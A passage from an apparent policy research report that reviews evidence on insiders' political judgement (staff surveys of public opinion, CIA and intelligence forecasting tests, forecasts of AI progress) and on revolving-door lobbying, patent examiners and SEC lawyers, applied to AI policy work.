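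Departing staff have less reason to please their old employer. But people who have just lost their jobs may remember their frustrations with the agency better than its compromises, and those who volunteer to be interviewed probably have a complaint or a favourite reform.

### One lesson on paper

Suppose a House member's aide is working on a bill like Moran's and wants to know whether the Commerce Department could meet the bill's 48-hour deadline for passing urgent reports to Congress. Congressional offices get answers to such questions through "technical assistance", in which an agency comments on a draft bill before Congress votes on it.

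Until recently, the aide would have learned how this works mainly from colleagues. Patarino, Apter and colleagues (2026) set out to map the process in *Reading the TA leaves*, a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. They surveyed current and former federal employees, interviewed 15 people who had taken part in the process, and convened a group of former congressional and agency staff. They found that it often involves up to eight entities.

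On their map, the aide sends the draft to the department's congressional affairs office. That office forwards it to the units that would do the work and settles any disagreement between them, such as when two units both want the new job. The department's lawyers usually clear the reply before it goes back to Congress. If the bill affects several agencies, the White House budget office may bring them together to agree on a position, which adds weeks.

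The interviewees estimated that the whole process takes three weeks to three months, although agencies can answer an urgent request within days. Agencies usually prioritize requests from committees, because a committee's interest suggests a bill may move. From these figures, a desk researcher in early December 2026 could work out that an ordinary member's office starting the process then could not count on a considered reply before the Congress ended.

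Patarino and colleagues also advise aides on how to ask an agency for comments on a policy. An agency may comment on whether the policy would achieve its aim, whether the agency could carry it out, or whether the agency's leaders like the idea. The aide should specify which comments they want and explicitly ask for edits to the text, since agency staff usually won't offer edits otherwise. Ideally, the aide would talk to the agency before drafting anything.

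All of that could be written down, but the aide still has no one to call. Patarino and colleagues describe congressional staff informally putting quick questions to agency officials they know and trust, but this works only for people who have such contacts. Staff in members' own offices stay only three years on average, so the offices keep losing these contacts.

The aide also has to interpret the reply. Suppose the department answers that a 48-hour deadline "would present significant operational challenges". This could mean that nobody works at weekends, which more money would fix, or that the department's leaders dislike the bill and are presenting their objection as a technical one. Someone who had read a dozen replies from the same office might be able to tell which. One agency has made this easier by adding a cover sheet on which staff state what they took the bill's goal to be and why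 they made each comment. A form can therefore replace some of the skill of interpretation, though officials who want to hide a political objection can still do so.

The map may be wrong for the Commerce Department because it is a composite. Everyone the researchers spoke to described the process differently, and some contradicted what others considered basic rules. A reader would still have to ask how the department does things. Insiders who have worked at only one agency may have the same problem, and may not realise that its rules don't apply everywhere.

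### Who gets in, and what they can repeat

The researchers who learned the most were at least partly insiders. Stevens held a government post. Maybin chose the health department partly because her think tank had strong links to it. Many of Kirshenbaum's interviewees told her they would not have agreed to take part in any other study, and she recruited others through people she had already interviewed. Most of her interviewees may therefore have belonged to overlapping circles of friends and colleagues. For the same reasons, another researcher cannot easily repeat the study to check it.

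Officials also choose what to show researchers. Maybin found that some of the most reluctant interviewees ran the department's formal arrangements for using knowledge, and suspected that the department did not work as it claimed to. British civil servants may not disclose official information without permission, even after they leave. To protect people, Stevens withheld the names of the policies he worked on, and Maybin promised to keep policy content confidential. Readers therefore learn how officials in general argue about a policy, but not which minister conceded which clause. A researcher studying AI policy would have to make similar promises and leave out the details a campaigner most wants.

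Some findings go out of date quickly, but the more general ones last longer. The directorate Maybin was studying was disbanded halfway through her fieldwork, though its teams carried on in much the same way. Maybin points out that Hugh Heclo and Aaron Wildavsky, who studied the British Treasury in the 1970s, also found that officials learned on the job and relied above all on personal relations. Someone preparing for a post in AI policy could still learn from their book how to win colleagues' support, but not whom to approach.

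Long observation can also change the observer. Stevens went in as a critic of how governments use evidence. In an early training session, he learned to make "killer charts", graphs so simple that the policy conclusion looked obvious. He spent many hours on them, and felt he had succeeded when a senior official used one to argue for faster action. He describes this with some irony, but he was using data in the same selective way that he criticises in the article. Carol Cohn, who studied American nuclear strategists from the inside, is the best-known example of an observer who noticed such a change in herself.

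### Could the observer do the job?

Maybin concludes that she could not have taken over an official's job the next day, even if she had identified the rules correctly, knew which people and agendas were on the rise, and had good social skills and judgement under pressure. She argues that some knowledge comes only from doing the work, and that without it she would at best make a good apprentice.

This is a serious argument for the strong version, because it comes from someone who had spent years trying to learn the rules from outside. But it is a thought experiment, and almost anyone is worse than an experienced colleague on the first day of a job. How long the apprenticeship lasts matters more. Within six months, Stevens was producing charts that senior officials used. Kirshenbaum's master's degrees in policy and science had not prepared her for the Senate, but she says she knew the language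 and culture of Capitol Hill within a few months. Both were probably quick learners, and neither claims to have matched a veteran. Even so, a research group that wants this knowledge doesn't need someone who has spent a career in government, though it may need to send someone on a placement.

The studies weaken the strong version most where it concerns general rules and procedures, since outsiders have now published many of them. They are weaker evidence that an outsider who knows the rules can apply them to a new case. Desk researchers mostly want to know what officials will accept, rather than to do an official's job, and observers could test how well they predict this. Before each meeting, Maybin could have written down which proposals she expected to survive, asked the officials to do the same, and compared the results. None of these researchers reports having tried this.

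## Surveys and forecasting tests of insiders' judgement

Political scientists have tested whether insiders are right about what voters want, and other researchers have scored intelligence analysts' forecasts. None of these tests involved AI policy staff.

### What congressional staff think voters want

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) compared what senior aides thought their constituents wanted with what the constituents told pollsters. In August 2016 the researchers emailed the chief of staff and legislative director, or the nearest equivalents, in every House and Senate office. They got answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Each aide used a slider to estimate the percentage of people in the member's district or state who supported each of five policies. The researchers estimated the true percentages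 by fitting a statistical model to large national surveys and adjusting for who lived in each place.

| Policy | Actual support, from lowest to highest district or state | How staff erred |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73% to 95% | 91% of staff guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50% to 82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39% to 69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low; nearly every Republican guessed too high |
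| A higher minimum wage | 57% to 90% | Nearly all Republicans guessed too low; Democrats tended to as well, by less |
| More infrastructure spending | 72% to 86% | Nearly all Republicans guessed too low; Democrats tended to as well, by less |

Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that Republican staff overestimated support for the conservative position by 20 to 49 points, depending on the policy. Democratic staff overestimated it by 5 to 11 points on four policies and underestimated it by 24 points on health care. The statistical model's own errors are too small to explain these gaps. On carbon dioxide, earlier checks had found the model to be within about 7 points of independent local polls, but 72% of the staff who answered were off by more than 7 points.

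The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average and for their current member for five, but those with longer service did not give better estimates on any of the five policies. Aides whose bosses faced close elections were generally no more accurate than others. Aides' own opinions of a policy made a large difference to their estimates. The average errors of supporters and opponents differed by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 points on gun sales.

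This casts doubt on the idea that years on the job improve political judgement across the board. But congressional aides who say they learned a lot on the job usually mean that they learned about Congress itself, such as what the committee chair will accept, and nobody tested them on that.

Insiders can have an excellent record of predicting votes and still treat a constraint as fixed when it is partly a misunderstanding. Suppose everyone on a committee wrongly believes that voters dislike a proposal. An aide who shares the mistake will correctly predict that the committee will reject it, but will be wrong about what would happen if someone showed the members a good local poll.

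### Lobbyists, donors and letters

Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to liberal groups and mass-membership groups, made larger errors. So did staff whose bosses raised more of their campaign money from the industries concerned. Staff from places with stronger labour unions made smaller errors.

This correlation could reflect informational capture or the aides' own ideology. Nearly all the business groups in the survey were conservative, and on most of these policies the public leaned the other way. Conservative aides who projected their own views onto voters and preferred to talk to conservative groups would produce the same pattern, even if the groups had not influenced them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of business from that of ideology, and they added two experiments to look for causes.

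One of these estimated how many staff had gained a new perspective on a policy from talking to a donor, a question few aides would answer honestly. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative or an aide from the other party, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a fifth, a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Nobody had to say which items applied to them. The averages were 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor.

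That figure is much less reliable than it sounds. With so few respondents, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to nearly 100%. The question also leaves open whether the money played a role, since an aide might learn something true and useful from a group that happens to be a donor.

In the other experiment, staff imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought they were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when they came from ordinary constituents and 29% when they came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but each group had only 17 to 36 people and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Staff were not significantly more likely to mention the company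 letters to their boss. If the result holds up, an AI company with a big office in a district could make its position look like local opinion by asking employees to write in.

Congressional offices have few better ways to find out what voters think. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior congressional staff in 2017. The offices logged every call, email and letter in a database and counted how many were for or against a bill, but rarely used polls on policy. District polls are expensive, and constituents never write about most issues. When an office heard nothing from constituents about a bill, its staff phoned organised groups with a stake in it and asked for their views. An aide who does this conscientiously for years can get better at judging what organised groups want without getting better at judging what voters think.

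### Politicians, lobbyists and officials

Elected politicians make similar errors to congressional aides. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, used surveys in which 3,765 politicians estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislators from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Republicans overestimated it more than Democrats did, even when they represented the same district. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators in those years, which Broockman and Skovron suspect explains the bias.

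Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied people closer to the practitioners in AI policy: lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and others who influence policy without standing for election. They found a different error, in which strong supporters of a policy overestimated national support for it by about ten points and strong opponents underestimated it by about as much. In *When elites misperceive the public*, a podcast interview with Furnas, Grossmann stresses that this happened across the political spectrum. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, reran the analysis with a separate national poll from the same period and different statistical models, and the results largely held.

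If Furnas and LaPira are right, insiders do not as a rule overestimate how conservative the public is. An AI policy office whose staff favour strict rules may overestimate voters' support for them, and an office of sceptics may underestimate it. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, looks for ways to correct such errors among elected officials. An easy one would be to give staff a recent poll.

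Insiders may still judge public opinion better than everyone else. Walgrave and colleagues (2023) found that politicians were more accurate than citizens on domestic issues. People in politics also tend to know which domestic policies are more popular than others, even when they misjudge how much support each one has. In several of these studies, the correlation between actual support for a policy and insiders' average estimate of it was between 0.58 and 0.97.

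Insiders seem to be much worse at judging public opinion on foreign policy. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, researchers asked 4,852 American foreign policy leaders, including officials, congressional staff, academics and journalists, to estimate public opinion on 24 questions. The correlation between their estimates and polls of 13,687 members of the public was close to zero. The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and so exaggerated how far ordinary people disagreed with them. In a 2018 experiment about a hypothetical military intervention, they underestimated public support by about 15 points more than the public itself did, and experience in government did not reliably improve their estimates.

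It is unclear which of these cases AI policy resembles. Staff who think of voters as people like themselves will probably assume that voters share their views, while those who think AI is too technical for the public may wrongly assume that voters' views differ from their own.

### The CIA's bargaining model

A test at the CIA came closer to assessing the knowledge practitioners claim to have. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had built a computer model that forecasts political decisions from experts' descriptions of the people involved. Stanley Feder, a political analyst who spent twenty years at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, tested the model more than 1,200 times.

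For each decision, experts on the country listed everyone who could affect the outcome. They then estimated each actor's position, how much influence the actor could exert, and how much the actor cared about the issue compared with everything else. The model used no other information. Feder then compared the model's forecasts with the experts' own.

Invented figures for the incident-reporting rule illustrate the basic calculation. The actors are arguing about how many days a developer should have to report an incident. Each actor's weight is its influence, on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplied by the share of its attention that it gives the issue.

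| Actor | Preferred deadline | Influence | Attention | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators worried about AI risk | 1 day | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| The bill's sponsor | 3 days | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| The committee chair | 7 days | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Party leaders close to industry | 15 days | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The weights add up to 150. Starting from the shortest deadline, the running total passes the halfway mark of 75 at the bill's sponsor, so the forecast is three days. If every actor paid full attention, the halfway mark would fall at the committee chair and the forecast would be seven days. An experienced aide could supply every number in the table and still guess seven days, because people naturally focus on the most powerful actors and forget that those actors are busy. The real model also simulates rounds of bargaining in which actors put pressure on one another and some change position.

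*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reports Feder's finding that the model and the experts were both roughly right about 90% of the time. But the model was exactly right, which Feder called hitting the "bull's eye", about 60% of the time, and the experts only half as often. When the two disagreed, the model was right.

If this result is sound, the experts knew the actors well enough to support a good forecast, since the model used only their estimates. But they were worse than a fairly simple procedure at working out what those estimates implied. A desk researcher with no contacts could have run the procedure but would have had no estimates to put into it.

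One reason for caution is that Bueno de Mesquita is reporting a favourable evaluation of his own model, which he also used for commercial clients. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green looked at the same evaluation and concluded that the experts and the model had done equally well, because both pointed in the right direction 90% of the time. According to *The New Nostradamus*, a profile of Bueno de Mesquita, Feder complained that the analysts' reports were vague even when they were correct. The model has to name a point on a scale and analysts do not, so some of the difference in precision may reflect how analysts write. They might have been exactly right more often if they had been required to pick a number.

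The psychologist Philip Tetlock had scored the forecasts of some 280 people whose work involved prediction, including intelligence analysts, as Cato Unbound describes, and had found expert judgement unimpressive. He made the more basic objection that a 90% hit rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can forecast a dry day in Phoenix. He also argued that beating individual experts is easy, because the average of several experts' forecasts usually beats them.

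Bueno de Mesquita has a good answer to the objection that the questions were easy. They included who would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, and the answers were far from obvious at the time. The point about averaging is harder to dismiss. In one reply, he used data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. A forecast of no change was more accurate in the 1980s, and his model was generally more accurate after 1990. That shows some skill, but not that the model beats an average of well-informed people.

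Rival models have also matched or beaten his. In a large 2006 comparison of forecasts of European Union decisions, the alternatives did better than the version he was then using, though he says a later version did better than they did. Using some formula may matter more than which formula is used. A research group could get much of the benefit by asking several insiders to fill in a table like the one above and combining their answers.

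Few analysts took up the method. Feder explained that they saw models as work for "methodologists" and their own job as knowing a country (relayed in Bueno de Mesquita, 2011, *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*). Legislative staff may well feel the same about their committees.

### Analysts against outside forecasters

The CIA test compared insiders with a formula, but more famous comparisons set intelligence analysts against members of the public. New Hampshire Public Radio's *So You Think You're Smarter Than A CIA Agent* (2014) reported that 3,000 ordinary citizens with only an internet connection were often forecasting world events better than CIA analysts. The citizens belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, and are usually said to have beaten the analysts by about 30%.

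The 30% refers to the Brier score, a measure of error, so lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed this evidence in 2022 and found it weaker than its reputation suggests. The analysts had made their forecasts on an internal prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as the group's forecast. The Good Judgment Project had combined individual forecasts using an algorithm it had refined over time. When its volunteers used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the 30% could therefore come from the method of combining forecasts, and the two groups may have differed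 little in skill.

According to a forum exchange that included Oliver, the winning forecasts came from thousands of regular forecasters together with several dozen "superforecasters", the people with the best records, so the project did not compare superforecasters alone with analysts. It also paid its volunteers $150 in gift cards for a year's work. Another proposed explanation is a "secrecy heuristic", the tendency to trust information more because it is secret. If this is part of the cause, relying on insiders carries a similar risk, because a staffer may give too much weight to something heard in confidence.

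Most such contests also make experts state probabilities, which is not how they normally communicate. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* describes this as possibly unfair and instead takes forecasts from reports analysts had written for their work. The same problem would arise with legislative staff, who are more likely to call a bill "a heavy lift" than to give it a 15% chance.

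Two researchers checked 1,514 forecasts that one government's strategic intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011. They rated the unit's accuracy as very good, and the more experienced analysts did better. In the congressional survey, by contrast, experience did not help. Feedback could explain the difference, because an analyst who predicts a coup finds out whether it happened, while an aide who misjudges voters' views on background checks may never learn of the mistake.

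Even so, many analysts dislike being scored. Researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, reported that when they mentioned measuring accuracy, analysts typically objected that it was impossible or undesirable. The researchers then showed that it was possible. Staff in political offices have more reason to object, since a written forecast that their boss's bill will fail could leak.

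### Forecasts of AI progress

The best recent comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts about AI concerns the technology itself. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and both forecast too low. AI experts did better but also forecast too low. The leaders of AI companies were the most accurate, and their forecasts were slightly too high.

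Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

Here the insiders beat the people who are supposed to be good at forecasting. Company leaders see models months before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they had better information. They also always have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and optimists look well informed when progress is very fast. A single 18-month period cannot show whether information or optimism explains their success. A slowdown would make this clear, because leaders who were relying on inside knowledge should lower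 their forecasts before outsiders do.

The result is also weak evidence of how well insiders forecast policy, because a chief executive who correctly expects a model to pass a mathematics test may be unable to predict whether Congress will regulate the model.

### Forecasts of AI laws

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of AI policy staff. The evidence is limited to a few remarks, such as Dean Ball's correct forecast about the federal moratorium on state AI laws and his mistaken one about the Action Plan. Senator Cruz's forecast about the timing of a committee vote is weaker evidence, because he chairs the committee and was partly announcing his own plans.

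Several past decisions would have made good test questions. On June 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a weaker, five-year version of the moratorium. She abandoned the deal the next day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, an outcome that would not have looked obvious two days earlier. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in September 2024, and a year later signed SB 53, the narrower transparency act that now protects some whistleblowers. A legislative aide in Sacramento could have known every vote in both chambers and still have had to guess whether Newsom would sign either bill. Prediction markets took bets on SB 1047, but their prices cannot show what insiders believed, because few traders say where they work.

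Asking staff which bills will pass would be a poor test because so few do. Suppose a desk researcher gives each of 20 AI bills a 5% chance. An insider gives 19 of them a 2% chance but gives the other 50%, having heard that party leaders like it. If only that bill passes, the insider's average Brier score is 0.013 and the researcher's is 0.048 (lower is better). If all 20 fail, the insider still scores 0.013 but the researcher scores 0.0025. The ranking depends entirely on one bill, which is the same difficulty as with the adviser who always says no.

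Questions about the steps along the way would be more informative, because the answers vary more. Forecasters could be asked whether the committee will vote by a given date, whether the reporting deadline in the next draft will be shorter than five days, and which Republicans will sign on.

The earlier studies also suggest separating three kinds of question. The CIA experts seem to have known the actors' positions well but been less good at predicting the outcome, and the congressional aides misjudged the public. So a researcher could ask AI policy staff where particular officials stand, what will happen and what voters think, and put the same questions to desk researchers and to a language model with access to the news. Averaging the answers within each group of respondents would keep a better method of combining answers from being mistaken for better judgement.

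If staff proved better than outsiders only at judging where officials stand, a research group would do best to ask them about that, get its polling from pollsters, and make its own forecasts. Currently, most groups that consult a former staffer ask whether a bill will pass.

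## Career and lobbying records

People who hire a former staffer may be paying for political judgement or for contacts. US lobbying records help show which, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to report their clients, the subjects they worked on and what the clients paid. Economists have matched these reports to lobbyists' earlier jobs in government. Other researchers have matched officials' decisions to the firms that later hired them, to see whether the prospect of a job made the officials more lenient. None of this work is specifically about AI policy.

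### When the old boss leaves office

A former Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist knows both how the Senate works and a senator personally. Clients pay one fee for both. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of the two by looking at lobbyists' revenue when the senator left office. The lobbyist still knew as much about policy and procedure, but the senator could no longer help clients. On average, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%.

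In *The Power of K Street*, an article about this research, the same economists put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice. Most of it came in the first six months, and revenue had barely recovered three years later. Revenue fell suddenly when the senator left, which counts against another explanation they considered, that weak aides tend to work for weak senators and both were already in decline. In that case, revenue should have slipped gradually beforehand. Contacts with senators were worth more than contacts with House members, and contacts with senior politicians were worth more than contacts with junior ones.

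The 24% probably includes the value of some knowledge. An aide who worked for a senator for years knows which arguments irritate the senator and how close to a deadline the senator will change position. Practitioners say they learn this kind of thing on the job. The comparison cannot separate this knowledge from the friendship, because the knowledge loses most of its value when the friendship does.

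The other 76% isn't all payment for knowledge, either. Suppose a senator's former aide earns $500,000 a year in fees from AI companies, and the fees fall to $380,000 when the senator retires. The companies that still pay may be paying for the aide's understanding of how a committee drafts a bill, but they may also be paying for the aide's friendship with a committee lawyer who still works there.

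In a 1989 survey that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite, lobbyists rated their understanding of policy and process above their personal connections. This is weak evidence, because it sounds better for a lobbyist to claim knowledge than connections.

### What clients pay extra for

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, too little to buy much, so they treated donations as a sign of an existing relationship. This measure misses many relationships, since it picked up only about 40% of the ties between former aides and the politicians they had worked for.

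They then looked at politicians who changed committees, and found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew to new subjects. A lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy should keep working on health when a politician moves from a health committee to a defence committee. Connected lobbyists took up between 17% and 77% more of the politician's new subjects than unconnected ones did, depending on which other factors the comparison held constant. Lobbyists from the opposite party did not follow, and specialists followed less than generalists.

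Clients also paid extra for connections more consistently than for expertise. A lobbying contract cost 8% to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the subject, and 3% to 5% more if it included a specialist. Bertrand and colleagues also estimated how much each lobbyist added to the price by tracking the same person across different teams. Lobbyists with many connections added 6% to 10%, while specialists added nothing. White House experience added another 12% to 15% after accounting for connections.

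Insiders' knowledge may still be valuable. Bertrand and colleagues defined a specialist as someone who did at least a quarter of their work on one subject every year, which measures knowledge of subjects such as health or defence, but practitioners mostly say they learned how an institution makes decisions. The extra money for White House experience might reflect that knowledge, or contacts that don't show up in campaign donations.

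Prices also depend on scarcity. Clients can get subject experts from industry or universities, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, but few people have a particular senator's trust. A research group that wants to understand Congress but doesn't need a meeting with anyone may be able to buy that knowledge quite cheaply.

Some evidence suggests that politicians themselves value expertise. Most of the lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the politician's party. About 17% of the generalists came from the other party, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists. A politician who only wanted friends and donors would have no reason to make this exception for experts. But the exception is small, since specialists from the other party made up less than 8% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while generalists from the same party made up 59%.

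Joshua McCrain found in 2018 that clients pay for former staffers' ties to other staff as well as to politicians. Former committee staff generally bring in less lobbying revenue than former staff from members' personal offices. Egerod and McCrain (2023), in *Lobbyists into Government*, suggest that this is because committee staff specialise in one policy area, while personal staff know more people across Congress. If so, the people who know most about how a committee writes an AI bill may be among the cheaper former staffers to hire.

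When lobbying spending on a subject rose sharply, lobbyists who had not specialised in it started working on it, and the specialists' fees did not rise with the spending. AI is attracting a lot of new lobbying money, so many of the people now selling advice on AI policy are probably generalists with good contacts.

### When a colleague takes a government job

Egerod and McCrain studied moves in the other direction, from lobbying into government. Between 2001 and 2020, 815 lobbyists left 412 lobbying firms, about three-quarters of them for Congress and the rest for federal agencies. With each departure, the firm lost an employee's skills but gained a former colleague in government. If clients had been paying mainly for what that employee knew, the firm's revenue should have fallen.

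Lobbying firms' revenue rose by about 36%, or $320,000 a year, when they gained a connection to Congress or an agency, compared with similar firms that had not gained one at the time. The firms did not attract more clients, but their existing clients each paid about a third more, either because the firms charged higher rates or because the clients used them more. A connection to Congress raised revenue by about 40% and one to an agency by about 20%, though the agency figure is uncertain. When Egerod and McCrain separately examined lobbyists who joined the first Trump administration in early 2017, they again found a rise of about 36%.

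This is probably the best evidence that clients value contacts for their own sake. But the former colleague may be telling the firm what is going on inside the office, in which case clients may be paying for fresh information as well as access.

About 35% of these lobbyists went back to lobbying, and more than half of those returned to their old firm. Those who came back from Congress brought in about $52,000 more in their first year back than before they left, while those who came back from agencies brought in about $110,000 less. Egerod and McCrain warn against drawing strong conclusions from these averages, because some lobbyists had not yet had time to return.

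### How long contacts last

These results suggest that contacts lose value quickly. When a politician leaves office, a former aide loses about a quarter of their revenue within six months. A contact may lose value even if the person stays in government. The rise that Egerod and McCrain found was clear for a year, but their later estimates were smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They had only 142 usable cases, so the effect may last longer than they could detect. A reorganisation can devalue contacts even faster, as Dean Ball found at the White House.

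The rest of a former aide's revenue seems to last much longer, since it held up for at least three years after the boss left. It presumably comes from general knowledge of Congress and many acquaintances.

Elections can also change the value of a whole party's contacts. In the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House, Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones. The gap was much smaller when Democrats held Congress or the presidency. When a chamber changes hands, contacts in the outgoing committee chairs' offices probably lose value too. Before hiring a former aide for their contacts, a research group should ask which of those contacts will still have power.

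All of these figures measure what clients will pay for, which may differ from what changes policy. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, explain that clients often lobby to block a change, and success leaves the law as it was. A client could pay a well-connected lobbyist for years without finding out whether the lobbyist's connections made any difference.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

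Why employers hire former officials also affects how officials behave before they leave. An ambitious official has reason to do the work well if employers want skilled people, but to accommodate those employers if they want friends in the agency or remember who did them favours.

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them, then identified the examiners who later went to work for such firms. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

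Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points when the average grant rate was 63%. The gap remained in comparisons of the same examiner across firms and of the same firm across examiners.

Three further results make it unlikely that the whole explanation is that examiners came to admire firms that sent in good applications and then applied for jobs there.

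- Examiners were also more lenient to other firms near the one that eventually hired them. In the strictest comparison, firms in the same postal district had a grant rate 5 percentage points higher, and these firms were plausible employers that happened not to hire the examiner.
- The favouritism grew when jobs were easier to get. It averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points in years when they were adding many.
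- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near the university they had attended, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

The extra patents also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

But the same examiners seem to have been better than average at the rest of their work. Overall, the patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this, but it fits the idea that employers want skilled people. An agency that tried to get rid of everyone who might leave for industry could lose some of its best staff.

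This can happen without a corrupt bargain, because an examiner may avoid annoying someone they might soon ask for a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that both sides can infer from past behaviour and industry norms what they stand to gain. Investigators looking for an explicit agreement would then find none.

### Lawyers who were tougher before they left

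The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left to join private law firms. If they had been seeking favour with future employers, their cases should have had more lenient outcomes.

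SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had, on average, been tougher than others. When a lawyer's future firm did more of this defense work than three-quarters of the other firms, the lawyer's SEC cases ended in 28% higher damages than when the future firm did a typical amount. The cases were also about 7% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and about 7% more likely to name the company's chief executive as a defendant.

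Better lawyers may both win bigger cases and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability using education and experience, which measure it only roughly. Even if ability explains the whole result, the result is still evidence against the idea that people heading for industry generally treat it leniently.

There were also some signs of leniency. Lawyers bound for the specialist firms obtained weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are likely to matter more in both cases, so these exceptions fit the theory that what employers want shapes what officials do.

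A bigger problem is that the researchers could study only cases in which the SEC had already brought charges. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. An official who wanted to help a firm would help it more by dropping the investigation than by losing in court.

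Later research gives this objection some support. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, describe work by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who found that SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions after stricter rules limited the jobs they could take next. The two findings are compatible, since lawyers who hope to join a private firm may bring fewer cases but fight hard in those they bring, to show potential employers what they can do.

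An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, raises a different doubt about the skill explanation. SEC lawyers rarely move to firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the work uses similar skills and can pay just as well. If employers only wanted good securities lawyers, these firms should hire them too, not just the firms that defend companies. Defence firms may want lawyers with friends at the SEC. They may also want the kind of inside knowledge practitioners describe, such as how the SEC decides whether to settle, which is much more useful to a company under investigation than to investors suing it.

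deHaan and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who arrive from industry are more sympathetic to it. Court results did not differ consistently between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. However, the researchers had less data on this, and court results could miss subtler effects, such as which complaints a lawyer takes seriously.

### Banks and agency heads

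Research on bank regulators is often cited to support the skill explanation. According to Duchin and Wang's review, more regulators leave for the private sector when enforcement is intense, and states with tougher regulators lose more staff. This shows that being tough does not prevent a regulator from getting a job in banking. But banks under pressure need people who understand the regulator, and might hire them whether or not they had been tough.

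Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under these heads than under those without private-sector experience, and they issued more new rules. Duchin and Wang compared heads of the same agency and allowed for differences between years. Still, a president who wants a more active agency may choose someone from industry to run it, in which case the person's background would not explain the increase.

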